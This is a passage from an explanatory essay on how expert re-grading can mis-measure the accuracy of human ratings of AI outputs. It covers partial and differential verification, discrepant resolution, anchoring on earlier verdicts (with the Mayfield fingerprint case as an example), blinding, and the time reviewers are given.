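To test how serious this problem is, Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening programme with 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured the test's accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true accuracy was 0.75. They then hid the reference results of about 90% of the people, mostly those with low scores, and used a standard correction to estimate the accuracy from the rest.

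Across 2,000 repetitions, the corrected estimates averaged 0.758, so the method was right on average. But the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.577, little better than chance, to 0.860, which would indicate a good test. With full verification, the range was 0.728 to 0.774. The 95% confidence intervals were also too narrow, containing the true value only 77% of the time. Cronin and Vickers calculated that the study of 5,000 people was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

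Verifying more people helped only when the researchers found more sick people with low scores. When they verified 60% of people and included a reasonable number with low scores, the range narrowed to 0.713–0.786. When they verified 60% but almost nobody in the lowest-scoring 40%, it widened again to 0.552–0.819.

Published studies have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers re-examined a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, meaning the test detected every case. Its researchers had found no missed cases among the women they verified, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. In a much larger heart study with 32 missed cases, the corrected sensitivity was 65%, and it would have changed only to 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

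Finding no flawed outputs in a sample is therefore weak evidence that none exist. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many there could still be. The paper is about programs that search health records for patients with a given disease, but the same arithmetic applies here. If 97 outputs drawn from 9,700 are all correct, a 95% confidence interval still allows for about 360 flawed ones among the 9,700. In the example above, the false positive rate could then be as high as 64%.

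### Experts who see only the disagreements

Another way to save the experts' time is to have two cheaper graders judge every output and call in an expert only when the two disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis. A re-grading study might use an AI judge as the second grader. Similarly, some benchmark audits use disagreement between models to decide which labels to check.

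Two graders can agree and both be wrong. Suppose an AI judge also approves 100 of the 160 flawed outputs that the raters approved, perhaps because both favor a confident tone. The experts never see those 100, so the researchers count them as correct. Even if the experts make no mistakes, the researchers find only the other 60 and report a false approval share of 60/700, or 8.6%, when the true figure is 22.9%.

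Hadgu (1996) argued in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* that the method, which researchers were then using to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia, makes a new test look better than it is even if the test used to settle disagreements is perfect. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, gives an example in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A perfect third test, run on the other nine people, matches the new test in eight cases. If the researchers then change the older test's result in those eight cases, agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%.

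Yet the two original tests were both wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, and nobody retested those people. The new test detects 44 of 51 cases (86%), but the revised figures make it appear to detect 45 of 46 (98%). Revision can only turn disagreements into agreements, so agreement would rise even if coin flips settled the disagreements, as the FDA points out. In this example, a fair coin would raise agreement to about 98% on average.

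Researchers still use the method because it is cheap. *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* cites limits on budget and time. When the new test and the comparison test disagreed in that study, the reference became whichever result two out of three tests supported. The new test was one of the three, so its own result helped determine whether it was counted as correct. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers investigated 62 discrepant results, left 34 of them unresolved, and reported that agreement on positive results had improved to 95.3%.

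As with rejected outputs, the experts should also grade a random sample of the cases on which the first two graders agree. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits this idea to Meier and gives a way to calculate the results. In the FDA's example, both tests were negative for 171 people, six of whom had the disease. Retesting a random third of the 171, or 57 people, would find two of the six on average, and counting each as three would give the right total. The estimate would be rough, because the sample might contain one or three of the six instead of two.

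### Different checks for approved and rejected outputs

Researchers sometimes get a second verdict on every output but use different sources for different outputs. Experts might grade the 700 approved outputs while a single junior reviewer quickly checks the 300 rejected ones. Medical statisticians call this differential verification. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, warn that it can bias results in either direction, depending on how accurate the second source is and how many items it covers.

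If the junior reviewer recognises only 70% of the 240 flawed outputs that the raters rejected, the researchers count 168 and calculate a false positive rate of 160/328, or 49%. If the reviewer recognises all 240 but also marks half of the 60 correct ones as flawed, the count rises to 270 and the rate falls to 37%. The raters' behaviour is the same in both cases. If the researchers assume that every rejection was deserved, they are using the raters' own judgements as the reference, and the rate is 35%, the lowest possible value.

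A single panel can introduce the same bias if its members examine approved outputs more carefully than rejected ones. Having the same experts grade a random sample of rejected outputs under the same conditions is usually better than running a cheaper check on all of them. If researchers must use two sources of grades, they can have both grade some of the same outputs and see how often the verdicts differ.

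Some outputs may get no reference label because the experts can't decide. Suppose they pass 510 of the 700 approved outputs, fail 140 and leave 50 undecided. Leaving out the 50 gives a false approval share of 140/650, or 21.5%, but the undecided outputs may well be flawed more often than the rest. For tests with unclear results, the FDA suggests calculating everything twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. Doing this with the 50 undecided outputs puts the share between 20% and 27%.

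### Deciding how many outputs to grade

Recent work has concentrated on planning the sample so that researchers know how precise the answer will be before they pay for it. Tang and colleagues propose checking every patient whom a program flags and a simple random sample of the rest, then weighting the sample as above. In simulations of 162 scenarios, analysing only the checked patients overstated the program's sensitivity by 13 percentage points on average and understated its specificity, the share of unaffected patients it clears, by 38 points. Weighting removed nearly all of this bias, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

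To choose a sample size, they guess how many errors the unflagged group contains, calculate the margin of error for several sizes, and pick the smallest sample that is precise enough. Their variance formula can also be used to choose a sample size for the running example, with experts grading all 700 approved outputs.

| Rejected outputs graded | Margin of error for the false positive rate |
|---|---|
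| 30 | ±4.1 points |
| 60 | ±2.7 points |
| 120 | ±1.7 points |

A panel with time for only 100 grades could instead take a random tenth of everything, which would be 70 approved and 30 rejected outputs. It would expect to find 16 flawed outputs among the approved and 24 among the rejected, so 16 of the 40 flawed outputs, or 40%, would have been approved, with no correction needed. But the margin of error would be about 11 points, because the number of flawed outputs among the approved ones would now be an estimate too.

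Tang and colleagues also tried a two-stage version. Experts first check a small random pilot sample, and researchers use the results to direct more of the later checks to groups that are large or whose members are hard to predict. For the 200 unanimous rejections and 100 close calls described earlier, this rule would split 60 grades into about 33 and 27, instead of the proportional 40 and 20. Even when missed cases were strongly concentrated in certain groups, the two-stage design reduced the typical error by only about 4%.

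They then applied both designs to real records of breast cancer patients. Reviewers had read all 3,336 patients' charts, so the researchers could compare estimates from repeated samples with the true figure. The program detected 63% of the cancers that returned within three years. Estimates from samples of 125 unflagged patients mostly fell between 45% and 87%. They varied this much because the program had missed only about 40 recurrences among some 2,400 unflagged patients, so a sample of 125 would contain about two. The two-stage design was no more reliable than simple random sampling. Both designs also depend on researchers controlling which patients are checked. When affected patients in the simulations were slightly more likely to be checked than others in the same risk group, the estimates became biased again.

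Sometimes experts can skip outputs without losing accuracy, because the missing grades couldn't change the answer. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*, apply this to systems that return a ranked list of candidate answers. They want to find how many candidates a system must return so that at least one is acceptable in, say, 80% of cases. Checking each list in turn until an acceptable candidate appears can waste a lot of effort on a few hopeless lists. Yu and colleagues instead check the top candidate on every list, then the second candidate on every list that still needs one, and so on, stopping as soon as the remaining grades can't affect the result.

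This cut the average number of checks on mathematics solutions written by two small language models from about 11,000 to 2,900 for one model and from 8,400 to 1,500 for the other, with identical results. These checks were automatic comparisons with known answers, but the reduction would matter more if each check took an expert an hour.

The same reasoning applies to a re-grading study with a yes-or-no question. If a developer wants to know whether more than 20% of the 700 approved outputs are flawed, the experts can stop when they find the 141st flawed one. If 160 outputs are flawed and the order is random, the experts would stop after about 614 grades on average.

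## What the experts know before they grade

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an opinion or number one has already seen. Expert re-graders who have seen a rater's approval, another grader's notes or the model's name tend to shift their grades towards what these suggest.

Even mild anchoring makes the raters look more accurate than they are. Suppose the experts in the running example are always right when they see only the output, but when they also see the rater's verdict, they adopt it in a quarter of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. They then pass 40 of the 160 flawed outputs that raters approved and fail 15 of the 60 correct outputs that raters rejected.

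| | Experts see only the output | Experts also see the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and experts agree | 78% | 83.5% |
| False approval share | 22.9% | 17.1% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 32% |

The raters have done nothing differently, but they now seem more accurate on every measure. The higher agreement is also easy to mistake for a sign that the labels are sound.

### Labels, names and queues

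The expert can see the earlier verdict directly, as a tick beside the output or a comment in the margin. A comment probably has more influence than a tick because it directs the expert's attention. If a rater has written "good use of the theorem" next to a step, the expert may check the step less carefully, or read an ambiguous line to fit the comment.

Knowing a model's name affects how experts grade it, through the model's reputation. An expert who believes a model rarely makes mistakes may see a missing step as a sensible shortcut, but see the same omission by a weaker model as a gap. This bias does the most damage when experts compare two models, because they are lenient towards one and strict towards the other.

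Experts can also infer the raters' verdict from the queue. If they know that raters approved every output in it, hiding the labels achieves nothing. Suppose an expert finds a type of passage that is twice as common in flawed outputs as in correct ones. If the queue contains all 1,000 outputs, of which 40% are flawed, the passage raises the probability of a flaw to 57%, and the expert fails the output. If the queue contains only the approved outputs, of which 22.9% are flawed, the same passage raises the probability to just 37%, and the expert passes it.

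That reasoning is sound if the goal is the best possible decision about one output, but the reference label then depends partly on the verdict it is supposed to test. Knowing about the queue can also have the opposite effect. Experts who hear that they are looking for outputs that fooled people will expect hidden flaws and may raise more false alarms.

### Four examiners and one fingerprint

In 2004, several experienced fingerprint examiners confirmed the same mistake, and most of them knew what a colleague had already decided. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published a detailed investigation two years later.

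On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A computer search of millions of prints produced a list of 20 candidates, and the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Four people then concluded that the print was Mayfield's.

| Examiner | Role | What he knew of other opinions |
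|---|---|---|
| Terry Green | First FBI examiner | His unit chief had glanced at the images and said they looked good |
| John Massey | Official verifier, retired from the FBI after 35 years as an examiner | Green had declared a match |
| Michael Wieners | Unit chief | Green and Massey had both declared a match |
| Kenneth Moses | Expert appointed by the court | The FBI had declared a match |

Two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally, and both noticed dissimilarities. Neither had time to finish, and one thought he might have mentioned his concerns in passing. In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its verdict and arrested Mayfield on May 6. Moses confirmed the match on May 19. The same day, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. It withdrew its identification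 five days later.

The mistake was partly bad luck, because ten features of the print were consistent with both men's fingers. This resemblance was so unusual that an examiner working alone might also have made the mistake. But Green had charted 15 points of agreement with Mayfield, and the other five matched nothing on Daoud's finger. According to the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, Green had marked none of these five when he coded the print for the computer search, before he saw Mayfield's. The investigators concluded that the examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print, finding its features in the blurry one.

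It is less certain that knowing the earlier verdict misled the people who checked Green's work. A panel of outside fingerprint experts called the later examinations "tainted" by that knowledge. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review, in which he did not examine the prints fully. But the official verifier was Massey, who declined to be interviewed and had left no notes on his reasoning. The Inspector General's office found insufficient evidence that the verification procedure had biased Massey.

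The investigators gave weight to Moses's agreement with the FBI because he had no colleagues there to offend. This is a reasonable argument against social pressure but a weak one against anchoring, since Moses also knew the FBI's verdict. He later said that his mind had "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" when he saw eight matching features. That shift could have come from an honest reading of two very similar prints, or knowing the verdict could have made it easier for him to see a match.

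The same investigation found that verifiers hardly ever refused to confirm a match. Wieners had not had to settle any disputes since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been very careful, or the verifiers may not have been much of a check. The Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), adds that examiners had been able to choose their own verifiers. If a verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could pick another without recording the refusal. Near-perfect agreement under such rules is weak evidence of accuracy.

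### Experiments on second opinions

To measure anchoring, researchers need experts to judge the same cases with and without an earlier verdict. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial with dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples. Each participant received one of five sets of 18 biopsies, ranging from harmless moles to invasive melanoma. The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?* reports that a panel of three specialists had also reviewed every case.

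The participants first diagnosed the slides without seeing another opinion. More than a year later, they received the same slides again with a diagnosis from an experienced colleague. According to Healio (2022), the 149 participants made 5,322 diagnoses across the two phases and were significantly more likely to move towards the colleague's diagnosis when they could see it.

Earlier diagnoses pushed participants toward more severe or less severe diagnoses, and led some to change a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports similar results among participants who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. An expert's assurance that they can ignore an earlier diagnosis is therefore poor protection against this influence. Most participants still preferred to see the earlier diagnosis.

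This is good evidence that trained specialists anchor on each other's opinions, but the size of the effect may be different when experts grade AI outputs. The pathologists saw a peer's opinion, and experts may give less weight to a crowd worker's approval and more to a famous mathematician's verdict.

A smaller experiment used the Mayfield case. Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had called a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. But the researchers told the participants that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* reports that three of the five now said the prints did not match, and a fourth called them inconclusive.

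Four changed verdicts out of five is a very large effect, but the sample was tiny and the story unusually strong. There was also no comparison group to show how many experts would have changed their minds without the story. These experts had heard that someone had already been fooled, so the result is most relevant to panels that know they are looking for outputs that misled people.

Experts who see an earlier opinion don't always copy it. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, found that outside information influenced both fingerprint specialists and novices, but novices more. The specialists became more reluctant to reach a conclusion. On an AI grading panel, such reluctance would leave more outputs undecided, which can also distort the results.

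### When people check a model's annotations

People who check an AI model's answer see that answer before they grade it, even when nobody has told them what an earlier grader thought. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2021) compared this kind of checking with labels that people had made beforehand. The task was entity linking, in which an annotator finds the names in a text and links each one to the right Wikipedia page, deciding, for example, whether "Jordan" means the country or the basketball player.

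The researchers ran two models on the texts of eight standard datasets with human labels, and treated those labels as if they came from a third model. They then asked crowd workers to accept, correct or remove each link. Each worker got a random selection of tasks, which could show either model's links or the original human labels. The researchers collected 167,432 judgements.

Both models did poorly under the usual scoring method, which counts a link as correct only if it exactly matches the human label. But the crowd workers accepted nearly all of the models' links, including many that method had marked wrong. They often accepted the models' links more readily than the original human labels.

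Ding and colleagues mention one possible explanation, the default effect, which is people's tendency to accept an option already in front of them. Workers could accept a link with a click, but rejecting it took a decision and further work. The other explanation is that the models were right and the original labels were wrong, incomplete or too narrow. For example, if an annotator marks "President Lincoln" and a model marks "Lincoln", exact matching counts this as an error, though most readers wouldn't.

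Both explanations are probably true in part. A readiness to accept links would raise the acceptance rate for both the models and the human labels, so it can't easily explain why the human labels did worse. That difference suggests real faults in the labels, although the models may also have chosen names that were easier to link. But even if the labels were faulty, the workers might still have accepted bad links. Nobody annotated the same texts from scratch under the same conditions, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

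Planting wrong links would help by measuring how often workers accept links that are incorrect. Suppose workers accept 90 of 100 links that contradict the original labels, and they accept 98% of links that are truly correct. If they also accept 10% of the planted wrong links, about 91 of the 100 disputed links are correct, which means the original labels were wrong in those cases. If they accept 70% of the planted links, the original labels were wrong in only about 71 cases.

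Expert re-graders could avoid the problem by answering the question themselves before they look at the model's answer. This works well for a diagnosis or a numerical result, but less well for a proof or an essay, because two good ones may have little in common and writing one can take days. A quicker version is to note in advance what a correct answer must contain and which step is likely to be hardest.

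### Notes from an AI assistant

Some panels now get help from an AI model, whose notes could anchor them in the same way as a colleague's. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) tested for this while building *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of more than 5,000 AI-written proofs with human grades. Their 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The judges didn't know which model had written each proof.

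After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, the researchers gave them summaries written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Each summary pointed out possible gaps and missing steps, but the researchers told the model not to give an overall verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

To check for bias, the researchers also had o4-mini grade proofs and measured how often its verdicts agreed with the judges'. Agreement did not change significantly after the judges received the summaries, so the researchers concluded that the summaries had not biased the judges.

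That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The researchers compared an earlier period with a later one instead of giving summaries for a random half of the proofs. Over the same weeks, they adjusted the mix of problems and the grading instructions, and either adjustment could have hidden a shift. A small shift might also have gone unnoticed. If the judges had graded 300 proofs before the change and agreed with o4-mini on 85% of them, a shift of about four percentage points could have looked like random variation.

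Agreement is also hard to interpret here because it should have risen even without bias if the summaries led judges to real errors that o4-mini had identified. A summary listing no problems could also reassure a judge about a proof with an error that o4-mini missed. That risk may be highest for o4-mini's own proofs, which made up almost a third of the collection. As a sensible precaution, the researchers left the summaries out of experiments in which an AI judge chose the best of several proofs.

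### Keeping the first verdict from the experts

The simplest remedy is to remove the raters' verdicts, comments and highlighting before the experts see an output, and to hide the model's name, as First Proof did. The experts still need the original prompt and any documents the model worked from.

Many details can undo the blinding, as the FBI's reforms after the Mayfield case show. The 2011 follow-up describes a procedure in which a supervisor chooses a blind verifier from a different team, who is less likely to have overheard talk about the case. The verifier receives one unmarked photograph, because the usual markings or an extra copy could suggest that someone had found a match. Examiners told the investigators that they couldn't guess the original conclusion from these packages. In a re-grading study, a file name, an identification number or the folder that holds the approved outputs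 could reveal just as much.

Experts may become stricter as they learn what to look for, or more lenient as they tire. If they grade all of one model's outputs before another's, this change will look like a difference between the models. Shuffling the outputs spreads the change across both models. It doesn't hide any information from the experts, though, or add unapproved outputs to a queue that contains only approved ones.

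Researchers can keep experts from assuming that raters approved every output by mixing in enough rejected ones, which they may also need for correcting their estimates. If they add only 30 rejected outputs to 700 approved ones, raters will have approved 96% of the queue, and experts who know this can still assume approval. They can't do so if the queue has 100 of each. They may still form a view of how many outputs are flawed, but they will apply it equally to approved and rejected outputs, so it won't favour the raters. The researchers then have to weight the results to account for the changed proportions.

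Forensic researchers have tested a related idea, the fingerprint line-up, in which the examiner compares the print from the crime scene with several others, including some that researchers know don't match. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports experiments in which line-ups reduced the influence of outside information on novices, and concludes that using them only for verification would also help. These results from novices don't show whether line-ups help experts as much.

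A reform team at the FBI wanted up to 10% of blind packages to contain "challenging" prints with no match. Examiners who tried to prepare these decoys found the work difficult and slow, and the laboratory dropped the plan. Instead, it sends some genuine cases without a match for blind verification, so verifiers can't assume that every print has one. Re-grading studies can find decoys more easily because raters already reject outputs in their normal work. But if most of those outputs are obviously bad, experts will recognise them and assume that raters approved the rest.

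When experts need information that could bias them, such as a reference solution or a colleague's objection, they can record their own verdict and the flaws they found before they look at it. FBI examiners now have to document a crime-scene print before they see a suspect's. If they notice something new during the comparison, they mark it on a second photograph. Had that rule applied in the Mayfield case, reviewers could have seen at once that Green found five of his 15 points only after looking at Mayfield's print.

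An experiment supports having examiners judge a print before they see the one it will be compared with. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether a print was clear enough to use. Examiners who saw it next to a print from a different finger were more inclined to say yes than those who saw it alone, even when the print was very unsuitable.

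In a re-grading study, researchers should keep both the original and the revised verdict. If experts who see a rater's approval change 30 verdicts from fail to pass and only two from pass to fail, anchoring is a likely explanation, and the researchers can ask the experts for their reasons. But people also become attached to what they have written. Green still believed the print was Mayfield's after seeing Daoud's. The Inspector General's office thought that when the Spanish police raised doubts, the FBI should have given the prints to a new examiner who had not yet committed to a conclusion.

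### When style reveals the model

Removing a model's name may not hide its identity from graders, because models differ in how they write. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only Euclid's starting assumptions and the propositions already proved. They compared these proofs with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

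The researchers compared pairs of proofs of the same proposition by dividing the number of earlier results cited in both proofs by the number cited in at least one. Two proofs that each cite five results and share four would score 4/6, or 0.67. Repeated attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 0.68 with each other but only 0.37 with the human proofs. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and other basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. An expert who knows this pattern could often suspect that a machine wrote a proof.

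The models also differed from each other.

| Author of the proofs | Average length in words |
|---|---|
| Human (Heath's translation) | 314 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 |

Length alone won't identify which model wrote a single proof, since proofs by the same model vary widely in length. But GPT-6 Astra also wrote only about 35 words per citation, while Opus wrote 74. Experts who grade hundreds of outputs may learn to combine these clues with recurring phrases and layout habits to identify the model. Li and colleagues didn't test whether graders could do this, or whether it would change their grades.

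Researchers can standardise fonts, headings and notation with little risk. Having another model rewrite every output in a neutral style would hide more, but that model might fix a flawed step or introduce a new error, and the experts would no longer be grading what the raters saw.

A safer way to measure the problem is to ask experts, after they finish grading, to guess which model wrote each output. If three models each wrote the same number of outputs, random guesses would be right about a third of the time. A higher score is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the experts recognized the models by their style. Experts who credit the best proofs to the model they think is strongest will also beat chance if they are right about which model that is.

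## How much time the experts have

Hiding the raters' verdicts and the model's name removes hints, but experts still need time to find the flaws. Wen and colleagues gave their ordinary raters three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. A reviewer with plenty of time can do everything a hurried rater does and then keep looking, so the slower verdict can serve as the reference for the quick ones.

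"Unconstrained" review can involve more than removing the time limit. Reviewers may get the full source text when raters saw only an excerpt, and they may be allowed to search the web, run code or consult colleagues. Suppose raters with three minutes and no tools catch 50% of flawed programs, while reviewers with no time limit who can run the code catch 80%. The improvement could come from the extra time, from running the code or from the combination. To find out, researchers need two more groups, one with three minutes and the ability to run code, and one with unlimited time but no ability to run code. If these groups catch 75% and 55% respectively, running the code explains most of the improvement.

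*Confirmation bias* (2025) avoids this problem in an experiment on a different question. Two groups checked GPT-4's long answers, and both could research them online, but only one also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. Any difference between the groups is therefore due to the guidance and not the web access.

### Hurried and unhurried readers

One of the clearest comparisons of quick and slow readers comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words. The team wanted questions with one clear answer that nobody could find by skimming.

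The 22 hired writers mostly had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a passage and wrote ten four-option questions about it. Writers earned a bonus for every question that careful readers could answer but most hurried readers got wrong.

Five readers then tried each question under a time limit. They could study the question and the options for as long as they liked, but they had only 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords. After that, they had five more seconds to choose an answer.

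Three or five other readers had no time limit. They read the whole passage, answered all 20 questions from its two writers, and marked whether each question was clear and answerable. The gold label was the majority answer among these readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if more than half agreed on an answer and most of the untimed readers considered it clear, which left 6,737 of 7,620 questions. They classed almost exactly half as hard, meaning that most of the hurried readers had missed them.

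| Readers | Agreement with the gold label |
|---|---|
| Individuals with 45 seconds | 48.2% |
| Individuals with no time limit | 91.2% |
| Majority of three new untimed readers | 93.5% |
| The same majority, hard questions only | 89.1% |
| The same majority, easy questions only | 97.0% |

Guessing would score 25%. The 43-point gap between the first two rows partly reflects the writers' bonus, which rewarded questions that hurried readers got wrong. Skill probably doesn't explain the gap, because the readers for both tasks came from the same pool of 45 crowd workers. The hurried readers also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they had become better at searching.

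The 91.2% figure is somewhat inflated because these readers' answers helped set the gold label. They also earned a bonus for agreeing with the majority, and the researchers replaced the work of readers who disagreed too often. The 93.5% figure is a better check because the new readers' answers didn't count towards the label. The new readers disagreed with the label on about 24 of 367 questions, and the figures don't show who was right.

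The untimed readers took only an estimated 50 to 60 minutes for 20 questions, or at most three minutes each, including the reading. They did so much better mainly because they had read the whole passage.

### When time and the web are not enough

Every answer in QuALITY depends on a text that any good reader can understand, while the science questions in GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) require specialist knowledge. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, and two other experts in the same field tried to answer each one. The writer could revise the question after the first expert commented on it. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried each question, with web access and large bonuses for correct answers.

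The outsiders spent an average of more than 35 minutes per question. They got 34% right, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, compared with 65% for the experts. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. The experts may also have been quicker, since a rough breakdown of the project's costs allows 15 minutes for each expert's attempt.

Artificial Analysis gives these figures for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, but the 65% expert accuracy is for the full set. Experts must have done better on Diamond, because it includes only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly and the other missed through a clear mistake.

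The researchers later restated the 65% as 74%. They read the experts' comments and found that in a quarter of the cases where an expert had disagreed with the question's writer, the expert had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement adds a quarter of 35%, or about 9 points.

The higher figure is a better estimate of how many questions have a sound answer, but the experts got only 65% right on their own. An expert on a re-grading panel could make the same mistakes, and there would usually be no answer key to reveal them. The higher figure also credits experts who disagreed by mistake, but deducts nothing for those who chose the writer's answer for a bad reason.

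Both datasets measure how well people answer questions, not how well they judge an answer that a model has already written and defended. Still, the results fit the idea that extra time helps people find flaws that anyone could find, while other flaws take an expert to spot.

### Do longer reviews catch more flaws?

Experiments that vary only the review time seem to be rare. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) came close in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They gave crowd workers two-option QUALITY questions, sometimes with a written argument for each option, and set limits of 60, 90 or 120 seconds. The limit made virtually no difference to accuracy. In the main experiment, which had a 90-second limit, most workers answered early, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate.

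An hour could still have helped. At 250 words a minute, someone reads 500 words in two minutes, a tenth of a typical passage. They could read the whole passage with an extra half hour, but an extra minute is too short to change how they work.

A more recent experiment, in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), gave people either sufficient or insufficient time and varied when they could use a language model. People with sufficient time were better at evaluating the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of information. But within that group, those who could use the model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without it. The differences between access conditions were modest, but they are a reason not to assume that every extra resource improves a reference label.

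Spending longer on a judgement doesn't always make it better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), graders of legal work took a median of 4.73 minutes to score an answer against a list of criteria and 1.92 minutes to pick the better of two. The quicker comparisons were better at recovering quality differences that the researchers had built into the answers. But the task changed along with the time, so the extra minutes weren't necessarily harmful and may have gone into filling in the form.

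A pilot experiment in radiology tested the effect of time pressure on experts more directly. Five radiologists each read 12 abdominal scans at their normal speed and another 12 of similar complexity at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed. This is good evidence that rushing experts makes them miss more, though the sample is small. It is little evidence about whether they would miss less if they read more slowly than usual.

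Most other evidence comes from records of ordinary work, where cause and effect are hard to separate. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, with 374 in which they missed one. Reviewers were more likely to have caught the defect in longer reviews. But finding a defect can make a review longer, because the programmer has to fix it and the reviewer has to look again.

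Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* instead reports that errors in brain and spine scans were associated with longer reading times, probably because hard scans both take longer and cause more mistakes. A smaller comparison in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* found almost no difference, with averages of 25.8 minutes for CT scans with errors and 25.0 for those without.

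Patent offices provide somewhat better evidence, because promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application, regardless of the application's difficulty. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. The parallel with re-grading is fairly close, since an examiner with too little time to find a reason to refuse an application tends to approve it.

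The benefit of extra time probably shrinks once reviewers are careful. *Computed tomographic colonography* examined radiologists who took about half an hour on average to read a bowel scan they judged normal. Those who took 16% longer had a detection rate about 1% higher. If that pattern held, doubling the time would raise detection by only about 5%. But these radiologists chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have differed in other ways.

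### Time allowed and time used

Reviewers may work quickly even without a time limit. In a pilot for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the better half of the judges took a median of 73 seconds to make a first judgement with no time limit. They hadn't yet seen the passage, so they had little to check. But when they could read it for up to five minutes, they took a median of only 117 seconds.

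Speeds also vary widely within a panel. Annotators for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. The fastest annotator took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest took 418. To read both stories in full in 108 seconds, an annotator would have to read more than 550 words a minute, leaving no time for the ratings. Some people can read that fast, but the term "untimed" covers reference labels from both the fastest and the slowest annotator.

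Reviewers may not open the documents they are given. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges picking the human-written document from a pair usually decided from a 150-word preview. Researchers who rely on slow review should therefore record how long each expert took and which files they opened.

Longer reviews also mean that experts can grade fewer outputs in a fixed number of hours. Suppose researchers have 100 expert hours for the 700 approved outputs in the running example, of which 160 are flawed. Experts could grade 100 outputs for an hour each or 400 for 15 minutes each. If they catch 80% of flaws in an hour and 50% in 15 minutes, with no false alarms, the results would look like this on average.

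| Plan | Estimated false approval share | Margin of error | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 outputs, one hour each | 18.3% | ±7 points | 22.9% |
| 400 outputs, 15 minutes each | 11.4% | ±2 points | 22.9% |

If experts spend less time on each item, they can grade a larger sample. This reduces the effect of chance but doesn't make up for the flaws they had no time to find, so the result looks more precise but is further from the truth.

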